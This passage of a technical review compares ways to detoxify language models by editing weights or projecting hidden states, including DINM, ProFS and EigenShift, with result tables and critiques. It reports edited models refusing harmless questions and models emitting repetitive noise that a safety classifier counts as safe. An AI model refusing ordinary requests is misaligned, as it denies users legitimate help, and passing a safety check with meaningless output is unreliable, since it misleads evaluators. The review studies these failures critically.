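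Defence success is the share of cases in which the edited model responds safely to the prompt used for the edit. Defence generalisation is the same share measured with the attack prompt removed, with a different attack prompt, with a different question, and with both changed. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier, about 97 per cent accurate, to label responses as safe or unsafe. They also measured question answering on TriviaQA, summarisation by word overlap with a reference summary, and fluency by a score that falls when text is repetitive.

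| Measure | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, before | After DINM | Mistral-7B, before | After DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success | 44.4% | 96.0% | 41.3% | 95.4% |
| Question without the attack | 84.3% | 95.6% | 50.0% | 99.2% |
| Different attack | 22.0% | 77.3% | 47.2% | 95.0% |
| Different question | 46.6% | 96.6% | 43.3% | 99.6% |
| Both different | 21.2% | 77.5% | 48.7% | 93.6% |
| Fluency | 6.66 | 5.28 | 5.34 | 4.58 |
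| Question answering | 55.2% | 53.4% | 51.2% | 47.5% |
| Summarisation | 22.3 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 13.0 |

Editing LLaMA on a single example thus protected it against more than three quarters of unfamiliar combinations of question and attack. The researchers edited the original model on one case, tested the result, and started again from the original for the next case, so these figures cover a series of separately edited models.

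The instruction s also accounts for some of the effect. Wang and colleagues tested the instruction and the weight edit separately. The defence rates below are averages of the five defence measures above.

| Version | Defence, LLaMA | Defence, Mistral | Fluency, Mistral | Question answering, Mistral | Summarisation, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.7% | 46.1% | 5.34 | 51.2% | 16.4 |
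| Instruction only | 64.8% | 71.6% | 5.89 | 40.8% | 13.3 |
| Weight edit only | 81.7% | 80.3% | 4.65 | 50.6% | 17.6 |
| Both (DINM) | 88.6% | 96.6% | 4.58 | 47.5% | 13.0 |

The instruction alone accounts for about half of the total improvement on both models, without changing the weights. The weight edit reduces fluency, while the instruction worsens question answering and summaries. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss in question answering to overfitting, because edited models sometimes refuse harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court. Such refusals may well come from the edit, but on average the weight edit alone left Mistral's question answering almost intact. The KL term seems to explain little of this, because dropping it from DINM lowered Mistral's score by only 1.5 points and slightly raised LLaMA's.

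On a separate test set, DINM also did better than DPO, with average defence rates of 97.1 against 93.7 per cent on Mistral and 92.2 against 84.2 on LLaMA. Mistral's question-answering score fell to 6.1 per cent after DPO and 42.9 after DINM. The 6.1 suggests that the DPO training went badly wrong, so this result is weak evidence against DPO in general. Self-Reminder, which only adds a safety instruction, had average defence rates of 77.9 per cent on LLaMA and 52.5 on Mistral.

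Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM begins to erase toxicity from the weights, whereas DPO bypasses it. As evidence, they applied a classifier to the edited weights and measured a 2.72 per cent reduction in toxicity. That is a small change to explain such a large difference in behaviour, and they call the mechanism hypothetical.

### When a safe answer is only noise

A model that answers every harmful question with "Car. Car. Car. Car." gives no dangerous information, so a safety classifier accepts its answers. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, call this pseudo-detoxification. On six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they tested DINM and FT-M, which fine-tunes the model on safe responses without searching for a toxic layer. They varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.00001 to 0.001 and the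 number of steps from 1 to 15, and used a simple program to detect severe repetition.

With a learning rate of 0.0005 and ten steps, DINM eliminated most unsafe answers to 50 SafeEdit prompts. But the answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B consisted almost entirely of repeated words. Of the six models, only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. Smaller learning rates caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers. The fall in DINM's fluency scores on SafeEdit fits this pattern, and Wang and colleagues had also noticed repeated sentences. Some of the defence successes in their table may therefore be meaningless repetition.

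Dong and colleagues therefore counted repetitive answers as failures along with unsafe ones, and chose new settings for each model on that basis. They then edited each model on ten harmful prompts, one after another, keeping every edit and testing the model on all ten prompts after each one. A developer would need to accumulate edits in a similar way, because a real service receives more than one kind of harmful request.

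| Model | Effect of accumulating up to ten DINM edits |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2-7B | Results worsened after more than eight edits |
| Ministral 8B | Unsafe answers increased |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B | Repetition increased sharply |

Dong and colleagues tried only one order of edits per model, so another order might give different results. Even so, a method that breaks down within ten edits in one order is hard to rely on.

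The language tests used 100 cases translated from English into eight other languages. The table shows how many of 100 answers from Qwen2-7B, the most robust model, were unsafe according to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human annotators agreed with at least 95 per cent of these classifications.

| Language of the edit | Language of the test | Before | After DINM | After FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
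| Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
| English | Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

Editing Qwen2-7B in English with DINM protected it in Chinese as well as editing it in Chinese did. On most of the other models, English edits carried over poorly to other languages. Editing in the target language also worked less well on those models, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and in some languages it made Ministral less safe.

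Dong and colleagues see little sign that FT-M's edits carry over between languages, although its English edit halved the number of unsafe answers in Chinese. Some of that drop may be pseudo-detoxification, because FT-M caused repetition in Qwen2-7B and this table counts only unsafe answers.

### Projecting toxic directions out of the weights

SafeEdit measures whether a model answers harmful requests safely, even when neither the request nor the answer contains a rude word. RealToxicityPrompts measures abusive language in continuations, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other, and their scores are not comparable. The methods below mainly test the idea that abusive language has its own directions inside the model, and they use RealToxicityPrompts.

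Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, look for directions that separate toxic from clean text. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), uses pairs of sentences, one toxic and one clean. For each of the later layers, it does the following:

1. Subtract the clean sentence's internal vector from the toxic one's, and stack the differences for all pairs as the rows of a matrix.
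2. Remove from every row the part that points along μ, the average vector of the clean sentences. This average mostly represents punctuation and common words such as "the".
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to obtain the k strongest directions v₁, …, v_k. Each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.
4. Remove these directions from the weight matrix W that produces the MLP's output:

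P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_k v_kᵀ

W_new = (I − P) · W

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the toxic directions, and the identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, so I − P removes exactly that part. Suppose there is one toxic direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), and the MLP would have produced (2, 1). Their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the toxic part is 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it gives the edited MLP's output, (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Attention heads and unedited layers can still add to that direction, so the edit weakens it but doesn't block it completely.

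Uppaal and colleagues tested GPT-2 Medium on the "challenging" prompts, using Detoxify to score the continuations. The table gives average toxicity as a percentage.

| Data used | ProFS | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 50 pairs | 30.6 | 47.4 |
| 500 pairs | 26.8 | 37.6 |
| 500 pairs, half of them with swapped labels | 28.2 | 51.4 |

With 500 pairs, ProFS raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO left it at 29.8. Perplexity here measures the edited model's own uncertainty in predicting Wikipedia text. It indicates how much an edit has damaged the model's general language ability, but is a poor measure of the quality of the continuations.

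Swapped labels hardly affect ProFS because v and −v give the same P. ProFS therefore uses the labels only to calculate μ, and it removes whatever most consistently separates the two sentences in each pair. In this dataset, the clean sentences come from Wikipedia and a language model wrote the toxic ones, so the removed directions could also include differences in style.

To check this, Uppaal and colleagues looked up the words closest to each direction. In GPT-2, the two strongest directions corresponded mainly to swearwords and insults, and the next two to general topics such as politics. They removed two directions from GPT-2 but ten from the larger models, and those ten may be more likely to include harmless topics.

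Removing the wrong direction can severely damage the model. Without step 2, toxicity fell to 9.9 per cent, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model produced nonsense. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), which scales down activations during generation, reports the same problem. Its largest useful reduction in toxicity was 14.8 per cent, with perplexity up by 1.86. Toxicity scores of zero came from incoherent text.

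### Projecting during generation

Singh and colleagues leave the weights alone and project the final hidden state, the vector from which the model calculates the next-token probabilities. They also find their directions differently. The model continues 2,000 toxic prompts, and a token counts as toxic if masking it lowers the continuation's toxicity score by at least 0.5. For each such token, they calculate the gradient, the change in the hidden state that would most increase the token's probability. The main directions among these gradients form P, and during generation the software replaces each hidden state h with

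h_new = h − β · P · h

The constant β sets how much to remove. In the example above, β = 0.5 would turn (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2).

They compared this with ProFS, which they call DETOX, and with EigenShift. EigenShift, introduced in *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025), changes selected components of the model's output layer without further training. The prompts and classifier are the same as in Uppaal and colleagues' test, but the unmodified GPT-2 Medium scored 54.3 instead of 48.0, so scores from the two papers should not be compared directly.

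| Method | Mistral-7B toxicity | Perplexity | GPT-J-6B toxicity | Perplexity | GPT-2 Medium toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.4% | 7.7 | 50.9% | 13.4 | 54.3% | 30.0 |
| ProFS | 34.8% | 8.9 | 42.3% | 16.0 | 24.5% | 33.5 |
| EigenShift | 34.6% | 11.6 | 44.8% | 25.5 | 54.9% | 30.0 |
| Hidden-state projection | 31.4% | 9.2 | 36.2% | 15.3 | 53.9% | 30.2 |
| ProFS and hidden-state projection | 29.7% | 9.2 | 34.0% | 17.5 | 24.6% | 34.2 |

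Hidden-state projection removed the most toxicity of the three single methods on Mistral and GPT-J. It raised Mistral's perplexity by 19 per cent, although Singh and colleagues conclude that it removes toxicity without increasing perplexity. On Mistral, ProFS raised perplexity slightly less and removed less toxicity. EigenShift nearly doubled GPT-J's perplexity.

The number of directions Singh and colleagues kept may explain the failure on GPT-2 Medium more simply than the reason they give, the model's small size. They kept 1,024 directions for every model, and GPT-2 Medium's hidden states have only 1,024 dimensions. If the directions span the whole space, P is the identity matrix, and with their β of 0.1 the formula just multiplies every hidden state by 0.9. That changes the strength of all predictions alike and removes nothing specific to toxicity. Even on Mistral, 1,024 directions make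 up a quarter of the space, which is a lot for a supposedly narrow target. Repeating the GPT-2 test with fewer directions, such as 50, would show whether model size is the obstacle.

Applying the projection only when a small classifier predicted a toxic token worked better on Mistral. Toxicity fell to 28.6 per cent, and perplexity was 8.6 instead of 9.2. But Singh and colleagues did not rate the continuations for fluency or relevance. In one printed example, the model turned an abusive opening into a remark about working in the service industry and then repeated "I'm a writer" three times. This continuation had a toxicity score of 0.0007. The projection may not be the cause, since the unmodified model also repeats itself in some examples, but neither of the main measures would detect the problem.

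### Edits compared with prompts

An edit to the weights is included in every copy of the model, unlike a rewriter or an instruction. A user cannot cancel it by adding a contrary instruction, although anyone who has the weights could undo it by training the model further. The three approaches have these advantages to different degrees.

| | DINM | ProFS | Hidden-state projection |
|---|---|---|---|
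| What persists | The weight edit, but not the added instruction | The whole edit | Nothing, unless the modified software runs |
| Preparation | A few training steps on one example | 16 seconds on GPT-2 Medium with 500 pairs | Generating and analysing 2,000 continuations |
| Added cost per request | Reading a short instruction | None | About 3% more time per token on Mistral |
| Exceptions for single requests | Needs a second copy of the model | Needs a second copy of the model | The developer can switch it off |

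ProFS took less than a tenth of the time DPO took in the same test. But all three methods require access to the model's weights or hidden states, whereas a prompt rewriter or an instruction works without it.

Developers should also keep the original weights, because once ProFS has projected a direction out of a matrix, nobody can calculate the removed part from what remains.

Two of these methods had only small side effects on unrelated tasks. On seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, Mistral's average accuracy was 69.6 per cent unmodified, 70.1 with ProFS and 70.0 with hidden-state projection, but 66.3 with EigenShift. These tests use questions with fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about a model's writing. An instruction can also have side effects, as DINM's did on Mistral.

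Unlike a model behind a rewriter, an edited model receives the moderator's comment about the "ape" in full. It is less certain that the edited model can still discuss the comment, because a projection that suppresses slurs affects both quotations and insults. Uppaal and colleagues show an edited Mistral model carrying out harmless requests that contain toxic words, but they give only examples and no success rate. That model had also learned from general preference data instead of the toxic pairs used for GPT-2.
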